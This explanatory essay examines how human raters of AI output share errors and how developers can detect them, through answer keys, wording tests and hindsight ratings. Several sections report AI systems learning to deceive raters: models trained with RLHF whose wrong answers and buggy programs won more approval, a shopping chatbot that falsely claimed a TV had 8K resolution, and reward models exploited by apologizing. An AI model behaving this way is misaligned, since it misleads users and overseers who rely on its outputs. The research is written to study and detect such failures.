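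In one of their scenarios, all four tests were 90% accurate, and without shared errors each pair would have agreed on 82% of patients. Shared errors raised the agreement between the first two tests to 87%. A model that assumes independence can fit the extra agreement only by overestimating how accurate those two tests are, which also shifts its other estimates. It predicted 79% agreement between the other two tests, which actually agreed on 82%, so the pair without shared errors appeared to be the problem. Across all the simulations, the model typically overestimated the correlated tests' ability to detect the disease by about nine percentage points. The checks did work in some cases where the independent tests were much more accurate than the correlated ones.

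In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) found that estimates improved substantially when they specified which pairs of tests had correlated errors. When they instead allowed for correlation between any pair, the model performed reasonably well if the shared errors were confined to patients with the disease, but in more complex cases it often failed to converge. In medicine, biology may indicate which tests to pair, such as two that both detect antibodies. Raters from one pool may all have the same habits, and a developer who already knew which habits caused their errors would have less need for the model.

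Knowing some of the correct answers helps more. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, studied tests for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Adding the true status of some patients to their simulations, as a reliable DNA test might provide, reduced the bias in the estimates. The researchers consider this information necessary where few people are infected. In the example with 100 outputs, checking a random 20 of the 84 approved ones would find about six wrong answers on average, and fewer than one such sample in 1,000 would contain none.

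The answer key has to come from a source other than the same raters' judgment, and the sample has to come from the system's current outputs, because training changes the mix of errors.

### Changing what should not matter

Suppose a developer has two versions of a reply that make the same claims, one in confident language and one in cautious language. If the wording doesn't affect quality, the two versions should get the same score. Any difference between their average scores, beyond sampling noise, must then come from an error the raters share. The developer can measure this difference without knowing the correct score.

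New raters from the same population can help show whether wording affects the verdict. If 100 people rate a confidently worded version of an item, another 100 rate a cautious version, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.28 points. Averages of 7 for the confident version and 4 for the cautious one would be clear evidence of an effect.

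This test measures only the difference between the two errors. If the claims deserve a 2, the cautious version is still overrated by two points, but the test cannot detect this because an error that affects both versions equally cancels out. Someone also has to suspect that confident wording affects the ratings before they can test for it, and has to be sure that it should not affect them, since cautious wording is sometimes an accurate sign that the evidence is weak.

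In an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the replies. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive replies. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with other crowdworkers' ratings of overall quality, although this alone doesn't show which caused the other.

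The instructions changed more than the tone. By the researchers' careful labels, the cautious replies contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, possibly because they were shorter, yet the crowdworkers reported more errors in them. Without the researchers' labels for a sample of 300 examples of each error type, a reader could not have told how much of the effect came from the raters and how much from the text. The models in this experiment are old, so its figures may not apply to current systems, but the method still does. A developer could avoid needing a second set of labels by editing the tone by hand and leaving every claim in place.

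The accurate material around an error may also influence raters. Benchmarks for summaries usually count a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence in it. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether human labels follow this rule. Five AI judges marked each sentence as supported (1) or unsupported (0). The researchers then calculated the minimum of each summary's marks, which gives the strict verdict, and the mean. For a summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. If raters apply the rule, their labels should follow the minimum more closely than the mean.

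On two of the four benchmarks, the human labels correlated more strongly with the mean than with the minimum for all five judges. On the largest benchmark, for example, the most accurate judge's correlations were 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. On the other two benchmarks, this was true for only three of the five judges. The researchers conclude that raters tend to accept summaries that are mostly right.

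The diagnostic uses information from outside the rater population, because AI judges mark the sentences. Mistaken marks could also produce the pattern, since one false alarm lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but changes the mean only a little. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how accurate the judges had to be for the comparison to be valid, and checked them against a person's labels for 492 sentences. All the judges passed, though the worst had an error rate of 28.6% on a benchmark where the limit was 32.2%. A reviewer also checked 78 sentences that all five judges had rejected in summaries that people had labeled faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. This review is stronger evidence than the judges' unanimity, since AI judges share errors too.

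If averaging is the problem, a developer could ask the same raters about one sentence at a time. Zhang and colleagues did not run that experiment, but they found that human labels for a whole sentence also followed the mean of its smaller claims more closely than the minimum. Shorter questions might therefore reduce the error without removing it.

Asking raters to explain their verdicts could suggest why they approve the open-access answer, for example if they mention the invented statistics, but people's explanations can be unreliable. In a study reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 participants compared pairs of AI replies, chose the better one and explained their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of 200 such trials, and 39 of the 50 never reported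 one. One participant had chosen a reply explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When the page instead showed a reply that called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

This is called choice blindness, and psychologists had earlier found it in choices between faces and in political opinions. Wu's experiment shows that someone who made the opposite choice can still give a plausible explanation, so a developer should be careful about using explanations to find the cause of a shared error. Varying the wording tests the cause directly, without relying on what raters believe about themselves. The experiment does not show that the original choices were wrong. Some participants noticed the swap but said nothing at the time, and many may have had no strong preference. Participants' choices matched the labels already in the dataset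 only 56% of the time.

### Giving the same people more to work with

If raters share an error because of the conditions they worked under, giving the same raters a search tool or a relevant passage may change their verdict.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested two such aids with over 420 online participants, on tasks that included answering questions about long passages, solving science problems and detecting deception. On the items where an AI model was least confident, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time. This rose to 38.3% when they also saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Accuracy improved by 17.4 percentage points on items where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The model alone scored 37.7%, so people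 mostly learned to follow its correct suggestions and did little to catch its mistakes.

The other aid divided each question into smaller parts, and people answered those on which the model had low confidence. This raised accuracy by 25 points on the questions about long passages but had no effect on how well people detected deception. The researchers suspect that the model's parts covered the topic of the conversation but not whether somebody was being deceptive, which would have drawn people's attention away from what they needed to judge.

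An aid can introduce shared errors because everyone who uses it may see the same mistake. The risk seems to depend on how much of the judgment the aid supplies. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by AI. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote 80.6% and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. The researchers then left the sentences on which the AI was confident to the AI and gave people the 280 on which it was least confident. On these, a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Dividing the work this way raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

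The researchers also tested ten forms of help on the cases that went to people. Search results and quoted evidence raised overall accuracy further, to 91.3%. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's verdict, confidence and reasoning, they relied on the AI too much. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate. The answer key came from other, high-quality human raters, so these figures would not show any error those raters shared with the participants.

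Written critiques can mislead in similar ways. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work on CriticGPT, a model that points out flaws in AI output. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. An imperfect aid can still be worth using. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined reviewers who used AI to check the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling that a court can issue when a defendant doesn't respond. The reviewers followed some of the AI's mistakes but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors.

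Extra time is the simplest aid, but it does not always improve judgments. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels that an AI had suggested, and those who spent longer made more unnecessary corrections. They may have begun to see errors that weren't there, or people who were already uncertain may have taken longer. Nobody assigned the time at random, so the result doesn't show that giving a rater more time would make their judgments worse.

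A developer can make that comparison by randomly assigning people from the same pool to judge the same outputs either with the source passage and enough time to read it, or without them. If most people approve the open-access answer without the passage and reject it with the passage, the rating conditions at least partly caused the original mistake. The reversal helps the developer identify which outputs to investigate, which another unaided panel would not. It does not prove that the second verdict is correct, since an aid can also lead people to reject a good answer.

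## Experiments that compare human approval with a hidden answer key

When raters change their verdict after reading the source passage, only an independent correct answer can show which verdict was wrong. Some researchers have therefore tested raters on tasks with an answer key that the raters could not see. Some failures can be detected without a key, such as outputs that a reward model scores highly but that look bad to almost anyone.

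### Failures that raters can see

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. They varied the penalty for drifting from the starting point to test how far a model could train against a reward model before the scores became useless. Labelers then compared each model's summaries with summaries written by the people who wrote the posts. Labelers judged that light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, they liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with their preferences.

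One heavily trained model's summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The model used much of the same wording for posts about a broken fridge and a work computer. The labelers probably belonged to the group that had supplied the training comparisons, so they were not strictly a new panel, but new raters are unlikely to have liked this text any better.

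Comparison with human judgments also revealed a less obvious error in the reward model, a bias toward length beyond any the raters had. The researchers asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether other people and the reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

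Labelers in the company's earlier project had rewarded copied sentences. To make the verdicts more reliable, Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and commented regularly on their work. The labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. This guidance dealt with a known mismatch, but it also brought the labelers' judgment closer to the researchers' own, which made the panel less likely to reveal a mistake that the researchers make too.

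Failures that people can see still occur. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), an image generator was trained against HPSv2, a model that predicts how much people will like an image. The score kept rising, but around step 160 the images became severely over-saturated. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies, and the language model trained against it kept apologizing until the training collapsed. More human data does not necessarily prevent such failures. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward model was trained on about 5 million votes by Arena users, but the developers still added a separate penalty for exploits they had observed.

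Researchers often notice such failures themselves or use another AI model to detect them. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, explain that human evaluation is too expensive and slow to follow a training run closely. They used GPT-4o instead of people in what they call a human evaluation. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the starting one fell from 51% after 79 steps to 47% after 158. They call this decline severe, though it is only four percentage points.

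They also studied where the reward model makes errors, using a larger reward model as the standard. The smaller model picked the better reply 76% of the time when replies contained only word choices that were plausible given its training data. When replies included other word choices, which became more common as training went on, its accuracy fell to 58%. Two repeat runs gave similar results. A new panel can often catch such errors.

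### When other raters supply the standard

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use held-out raters to forecast how much people will like a system's outputs before the developer optimizes it. They start with a fixed set of outputs that several people have rated. Each output also has a proxy score r, which can come from an AI judge or from one of the raters. Instead of training a model, they give each output a weight proportional to exp(tr) and calculate how the average rating from the other raters changes as t increases. For small changes in the weights, the gain is approximately

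A√d + Bd,

where d measures how far the weights have moved from being equal, and

A = √2 Cov(J, r) / σᵣ.

J is the average rating from the held-out raters, and σᵣ is the standard deviation of the proxy scores. A positive A means favoring high scores raises human ratings at first, and a negative B means the gain begins to level off. Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30% of the items in sets of rated summaries, translations and stories. With both coefficients, they predicted the gains on the other 70% more accurately than with A alone.

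They say explicitly that J is an average of human ratings and not an unobserved truth. If we write J as q + s, true quality plus the raters' shared error, and ignore leftover noise, then

A = √2 [Cov(q, r) + Cov(s, r)] / σᵣ.

A proxy that tracks only the shared error therefore has a positive A, and the held-out raters report a gain even though quality has not changed. B splits in the same way. Suppose that J has a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy. At d = 0.1, the largest shift Choi and colleagues tested, the first term predicts a gain of 0.22 points. That gain could be real improvement, shared error, or a mix of the two. Separating them requires measuring q.

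### Approval rises while correctness does not

Wen and colleagues presented an experiment at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025 that compared language models' outputs before and after training. It used two tasks that already had an answer key.

The reading task, which produced the open-access answer, used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. For each question, three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct option. Wen and colleagues kept that option and the wrong one with the most votes, and the language model argued for one of the two. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, then had three minutes to read the passage and the model's argument and decide which option was correct.

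In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, which people had designed without a time limit. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs.

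Wen and colleagues took steps to avoid careless evaluations. They hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for programming, and dropped those who did badly or cheated in a practice round, including people who just agreed with the model. They paid evaluators more for correct verdicts, did not tell them which model had produced an output, and never showed anyone the same question twice. Evaluators stated how confident they were that an output was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval.

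For the reading task, the researchers trained one model against a task-specific reward model and another against a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they first watched how evaluators worked and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. A correct program passes every test, so the only possible error was to reward a wrong program.

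| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | False positive rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

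Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, but a developer who had only the approval rates would have concluded each time that the model had improved.

We can estimate how many of the extra mistakes were wrong outputs approved and how many were correct outputs rejected. Approving a wrong output raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while rejecting a correct one raises the error rate and lowers the approval rate. So if the share of correct outputs stays constant, half the sum of the two changes is the increase in wrong outputs approved, and half the difference is the increase in correct outputs rejected. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators approved about 11 more wrong answers per 100 outputs and rejected about 5 more correct ones. In programming, they approved about 14 more wrong programs and rejected almost no additional correct ones.

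The false positive rates compare the two models only on questions that both got wrong, so their rise can't be due to the trained model failing on a harder set of questions. The rise also occurred among most evaluators. In the reading task, error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one. In programming, they rose for 90%. The evidence was weaker for programming, which had only ten evaluators (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for both reading comparisons).

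People also did not put in less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them.

### Why the wrong programs passed

Evaluators who check programs in the same way can miss the same errors. Wen and colleagues found that the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. In one pair of programs, the evaluator caught the error in the starting model's version, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but approved the trained model's version, which passed only 26.8%.

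The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their tests. The programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

One person's verdict had a correlation of 0.63 with another person's, 0.59 with the two-test training signal, and 0.49 with correctness on the full answer key. The two simple tests therefore predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did, and better than the full answer key did.

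A signal could have a correlation above 0.63 with one person's verdict, because the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators includes the individual noise of both. If evaluators depart from the group's average verdict independently, a signal that predicted the average perfectly would have a correlation of √0.63, or 0.79, with a single evaluator. Dividing the other two figures by 0.79 gives estimated correlations with the average verdict of 0.74 for the training signal and 0.62 for correctness. The signal therefore only partly matched the evaluators' common judgment, which only partly matched correctness. The study's design affects these numbers, because Wen and colleagues modeled the signal on what they had seen evaluators do, and because the key counts a program that passes 33 of 34 tests as wrong, though an evaluator might reasonably think it nearly right.

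When the researchers rewarded the models for being correct according to the key, correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. The false positive rate rose much less than before. Evaluators often found the reading model's explanations unconvincing and marked themselves as unsure, because this training had not rewarded the model for good explanations. This comparison, on 160 of the original 250 questions, suggests that the persuasive errors came from rewarding the models for something other than correctness, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

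### The dispute over the training setup

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the code had produced much of the effect. When they reran the experiment's training on the reading task, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues traced this to missing text. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so it couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. The language model received only the beginning of the passage, cut to about a tenth of the average length. When the researchers had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that 86–88% didn't contain enough information to answer the questions. A model given so little text usually can't work out the right answer, but it can still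 earn a higher reward by sounding right.

They then trained again with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and revised the prompts so that the model reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the full passages.

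| Training run | Accuracy after training | Did the score rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | near chance, slightly lower than before | yes |
| New model and prompts, passages still missing or cut | near chance | no |
| New model and prompts, full passages | above 70% | no |

Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original runs. The middle row does not support this, because the pattern they were looking for had already disappeared while the text was still missing. The model learned to answer correctly because it had the full passages. Accuracy stopped falling because of the new model or the new prompts, but Chandna and colleagues did not test those two changes separately.

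The reruns also did not include human evaluators. A model whose accuracy stays near chance could still learn to write more convincing arguments, and people might then approve more of its wrong answers. The reruns cannot show whether that happened, even in the run with full passages, where about 28% of answers were still wrong.

The programming task had similar but milder faults. The code cut off about 35% of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the training for this task or for the task-specific reward model.

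In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers defended the flaws as part of the design. They called the experiment a model organism, the AI safety term for a system built to display a problem so that researchers can study it. They wrote that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and that they had neither instructed the model to deceive anyone nor rewarded deception directly. They also pointed out that widely used training software commonly shortens texts, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones.

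This defense fits poorly with the original paper, which presents the training as a standard pipeline and contrasts it with experiments that deliberately induce bad behavior. An appendix does omit the passage from the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, although that model saw part of it, so a reader could not have known what was missing. The reply cites earlier research in which human judges also lacked the full passage. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

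### What survives the critique

The original paper makes a claim about training and a claim about people, and the critique affects them differently. The claim about training is that ordinary RLHF makes a model better at defending wrong answers. The reading experiment is now weak evidence for this, because a developer who wanted correct answers would normally let both models read the text, and training made the model much more accurate in the one setting that Chandna and colleagues repaired. They do not dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but they think the original experiment greatly exaggerates the effect.

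The claim about people is that newly recruited evaluators approved wrong answers more often after the training than before it. The evaluators had the passages, so the text missing from training does not explain their mistakes. The critique did not retest the evaluators, and their results still stand as evidence from 45 people on two tasks. This claim is more relevant to someone relying on a new panel, because a persuasive wrong answer can mislead the panel whatever flaw in the training produced it.

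The quality of the training still affects how much harm such answers do. If the repaired model's wrong answers were as persuasive as the original ones, evaluators would approve 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% after. Wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 per 100 in the repaired run, so the number approved would fall from about 24 to about 20 per 100 outputs. The model would have improved, even though the panel would be worse at judging its mistakes. Nobody has measured how often evaluators approve the repaired model's wrong answers.

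The experiment also found faults in both the reward model and the human evaluators. The reward model scored arguments about a passage it never received. The evaluators approved about 65% of the wrong answers given after training with the task-specific reward model, counting only questions that both models had missed. They rejected the other 35% or so, and any of these that the reward model had scored highly were reward-model errors. Repairing the reward model might have prevented many of the bad answers, but it would not have made the evaluators better at recognizing them.

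### What an answer key can settle

An answer key can reveal a mistake that raters share by showing that an answer they approved is wrong. The key must be independent of the raters, meaning that its errors do not have the same cause as theirs. The two keys that Wen and colleagues used meet this condition to different degrees.

The reading key also came from human judgment, but the people who made it had as much time as they wanted. At an ordinary speed of about 250 words a minute, an evaluator could read only about a fifth of a typical passage in three minutes. The key can therefore expose mistakes that come from hurrying. It is less likely to expose a misreading that persists however long people spend on the text, because the people who made the key may have misread it too. The experiment did not vary the time limit, so it does not show how many of the evaluators' errors more time would have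 prevented.

The programming key depends less on anyone's impression of the output. People wrote the tests, but a computer runs them, so looking convincing doesn't help a program pass. Failing a sound test proves that the program is wrong. Passing all 34 tests is weaker evidence that it is right, because the people who wrote the tests may have forgotten the same unusual case as the people judging the program.

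An answer key can also reveal errors only in the part of an answer it grades. The reading key grades only the chosen option, so a model that picks the right option but supports it with invented quotations gets full credit. Evaluators who approve that answer count as correct, even if they believed the quotations. A developer who wants honest arguments would need another check, such as searching the passage for each quotation.

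A developer who wants to use the answer key as a check has to keep it out of training. In the programming task, the reward used two of the benchmark's tests, and the trained model could produce programs that passed simple tests but failed most of the others. Using the full key as the reward worked much better, but it also rewarded the model for satisfying those particular tests, including any mistakes in them. Checking that model properly would require new problems with tests that weren't used in its training.

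## Studies that wait for the consequences

Programming problems and reading tests have answer keys, but most advice doesn't. Nobody can look up the right laptop for a particular customer. However, the customer will eventually find out whether their laptop does what they need, and a developer can wait until then to ask for a rating.

### How an outcome breaks the circle

People who rate advice before acting on it have to predict what it will lead to, and the advice itself is often their main evidence. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this foresight feedback. An AI system trained on it can get higher ratings by giving better advice or by making people more optimistic about its advice. Thumbs-up ratings of chatbot replies are mostly foresight feedback, and they contributed to an overly flattering update of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. With hindsight feedback, people rate the advice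 after seeing its consequences. They don't have to predict anything, so the system can't raise its ratings by distorting their predictions.

In slightly simplified notation, the two kinds of feedback estimate different quantities:

foresight value = Σ b(w|z) U(w, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(w) U(w, z).

Here w is a possible state of the world, such as a TV having a certain resolution, and z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. The customer assigns probability b(w|z) to each w, and U is the benefit they get from what they then decide to do. P(w) is the probability of w according to a source that the conversation cannot influence, so the conversation affects the hindsight value only through U. It should affect U, because advice is supposed to change decisions.

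Suppose a customer needs a TV with 8K resolution. The right TV is worth 1 to them, the wrong one −1, and leaving without a TV 0. The listing for the cheapest TV doesn't give its resolution, and 30% of such TVs have 8K. An honest chatbot explains this, so the customer expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from buying and leaves without a TV. A dishonest chatbot states that the TV has 8K. If the customer is now 90% sure of it, they expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and buy the TV. Customers rating in foresight would therefore put the dishonest chatbot 0.8 ahead of the honest one, but once they know the TV's resolution, they would put it 0.4 behind on average. A new panel of customers who heard the same false claim would form much the same expectation, so they would also prefer the dishonest chatbot in foresight.

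### The simulated shop

Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop to test this. For each conversation, they picked a type of product and created three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but customers had to ask about them. Each customer had one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution, and some also wanted the lowest price. True utility was −1 if the customer bought something that failed the requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If the purchase met the requirement, true utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid.

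Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, simulated the customers. It compared conversations with two chatbots and chose the service it found more satisfying, and the researchers trained smaller models on 10,000 such choices. In one version, the simulated customer chose right after the conversations. In another, it first learned whether the item it had bought met the requirement.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. A Llama 2 model trained this way reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Since a purchase can't score below −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that failed their requirement. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in simulations of restaurant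 recommendations and advice on online courses.

The trained models' replies show how this happened. In one conversation, two TVs had 8K resolution, at $1,860 and $1,438, and the resolution of a third, at $1,010, was unspecified. The model trained on immediate feedback claimed that the third had 8K, and the customer bought it. The model trained on hindsight feedback recommended the $1,438 TV, the cheapest one known to be suitable.

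These customers were all simulated, so the researchers also tested how closely their choices resembled people's. In ten scenarios, with 30 participants each, the language model always preferred the same store as most participants. Its decisions about what to buy matched theirs 95% of the time.

### The same people, before and after

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online for their main human study. Each participant used one chatbot in one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used a Llama 3 model trained on immediate feedback, and half used the same model trained on hindsight feedback. Participants received a requirement, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy something, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which gave the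 regret rate.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The same participants gave both ratings in a study that took about five minutes. Their general knowledge and taste in customer service had no time to change, so the drop from 3.74 to 2.65 came from what they had just learned. The original error was therefore due to the rating conditions, and the same rater population could correct it once those conditions changed.

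More participants would not have corrected the error in the first ratings, which favored the worse chatbot by 0.05 points. That difference is well within sampling noise. If it is real, a developer would need about 6,200 people per chatbot for an 80% chance of detecting it, and would then conclude that the worse chatbot was better.

Liang and colleagues found that, among people who used the hindsight-trained model, those with higher true utility tended to give higher immediate ratings, but they found no significant relationship among people who used the other model. A developer who had validated immediate ratings on the hindsight-trained model, which was the more truthful of the two, would therefore have trusted them too much on the other.

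The study tests the effect of learning the outcome better than it tests the effect of waiting for it. The researchers told participants what requirement to shop for, and participants read the outcome on a screen instead of being disappointed by a TV at home. The researchers also prepared the chatbots' answers in advance, so the 200 participants responded to only ten scenarios, a small sample of what each chatbot might do. The hindsight-trained model did consistently better across those scenarios.

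### Popular professors and later courses

Outside the laboratory, the consequences of a rated service can take months to appear. Universities commonly judge teaching by evaluations that students fill in before they have had much chance to use what they learned. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, compared these evaluations with how the professors' students did in later courses at the US Air Force Academy.

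The academy was unusually suitable for this because it assigned students to professors at random and required them to take the follow-on courses. Random assignment kept popular professors from ending up with stronger or more motivated students. According to a passage from the paper reproduced in *student evaluations & college calculus at the USAFA* (2010), even a student who had a terrible calculus professor and switched to the humanities still had to take the second calculus course and six engineering courses. At most universities, such students could avoid mathematics, and their later difficulties would never appear in the data.

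Carrell and West's data covered more than 10,000 students. Students whose mathematics professors produced good results in the first course did significantly worse, on average, in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. Students of higher-ranked or more experienced professors tended to do worse in that professor's course but better afterward. Student evaluations predicted achievement in the current course but predicted later achievement poorly. *student evaluations and teacher quality* (2010), a blog post about the study, describes the relationship between evaluations and later achievement as negative.

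A possible explanation is that some professors taught to the test. All professors saw the exam in advance and could spend more time on what it covered, at the expense of material students would need later. Students in such a course had good reason to think it was going well, because they were doing well on its exam. Another class taught by the same professor would probably think so too. Students couldn't know how they would have done later under a different professor, but the researchers could make that comparison for whole groups because students were randomly assigned to professors.

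*Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated* describes the correlation between professors' effects on the first course and on the follow-on course as negative but small. A student can also do well in follow-on engineering exams without becoming a good engineer. But the students' opinion of their first professor played no part in the later grades, so the two measures could differ.

### Developers who felt faster

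METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a larger gap between opinion and measurement among software developers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a random draw with even odds then determined whether the programmer could use AI tools.

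| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterward | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The developers later estimated that AI had reduced their time by 20%, so a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 80 minutes with it. Based on the measurements, it would take 119 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown may have been small or substantial, but a 20% saving is far outside the interval.

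The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the times the tasks took, both with and without AI. They were wrong mainly about how AI changed those times. The 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts made the same mistake to a greater degree, so polling more of them would not have helped.

The "measured" times were also human reports, because developers logged how long they had worked on each task. But they did not have to imagine how long the task would have taken under the other condition. If developers always underreported their time by 10%, the error would cancel when the researchers divided one condition's average by the other's. Screen recordings provided a check on some of the logs. The developers may still have had good reason to like the tools, since some found that working with AI took less effort.

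Nobody was using the ratings in these two field studies to train an AI system, so the studies show that people's impressions can differ from consequences even without optimization. In Liang and colleagues' simulation, training made the difference larger.

### How METR's result stands now

Developers in the first study used tools from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown should not be applied to current tools. METR began a second experiment in August 2025. Its February 2026 report, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* by Becker, Rush and colleagues, estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for ten developers from the first study, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For 47 new developers, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

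METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing, so the most enthusiastic users were missing from the experiment. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour, which probably kept others away. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Random assignment cannot correct for this because the missing tasks were never assigned. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If developers hold back half of the tasks on which AI would help, a perfectly run experiment on the remaining tasks will find a saving of only 17%.

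Measuring time had also become harder, because developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while the agent was busy, and it was unclear how much of that time belonged to the original task. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. This suggests that they were partly right about where AI helps.

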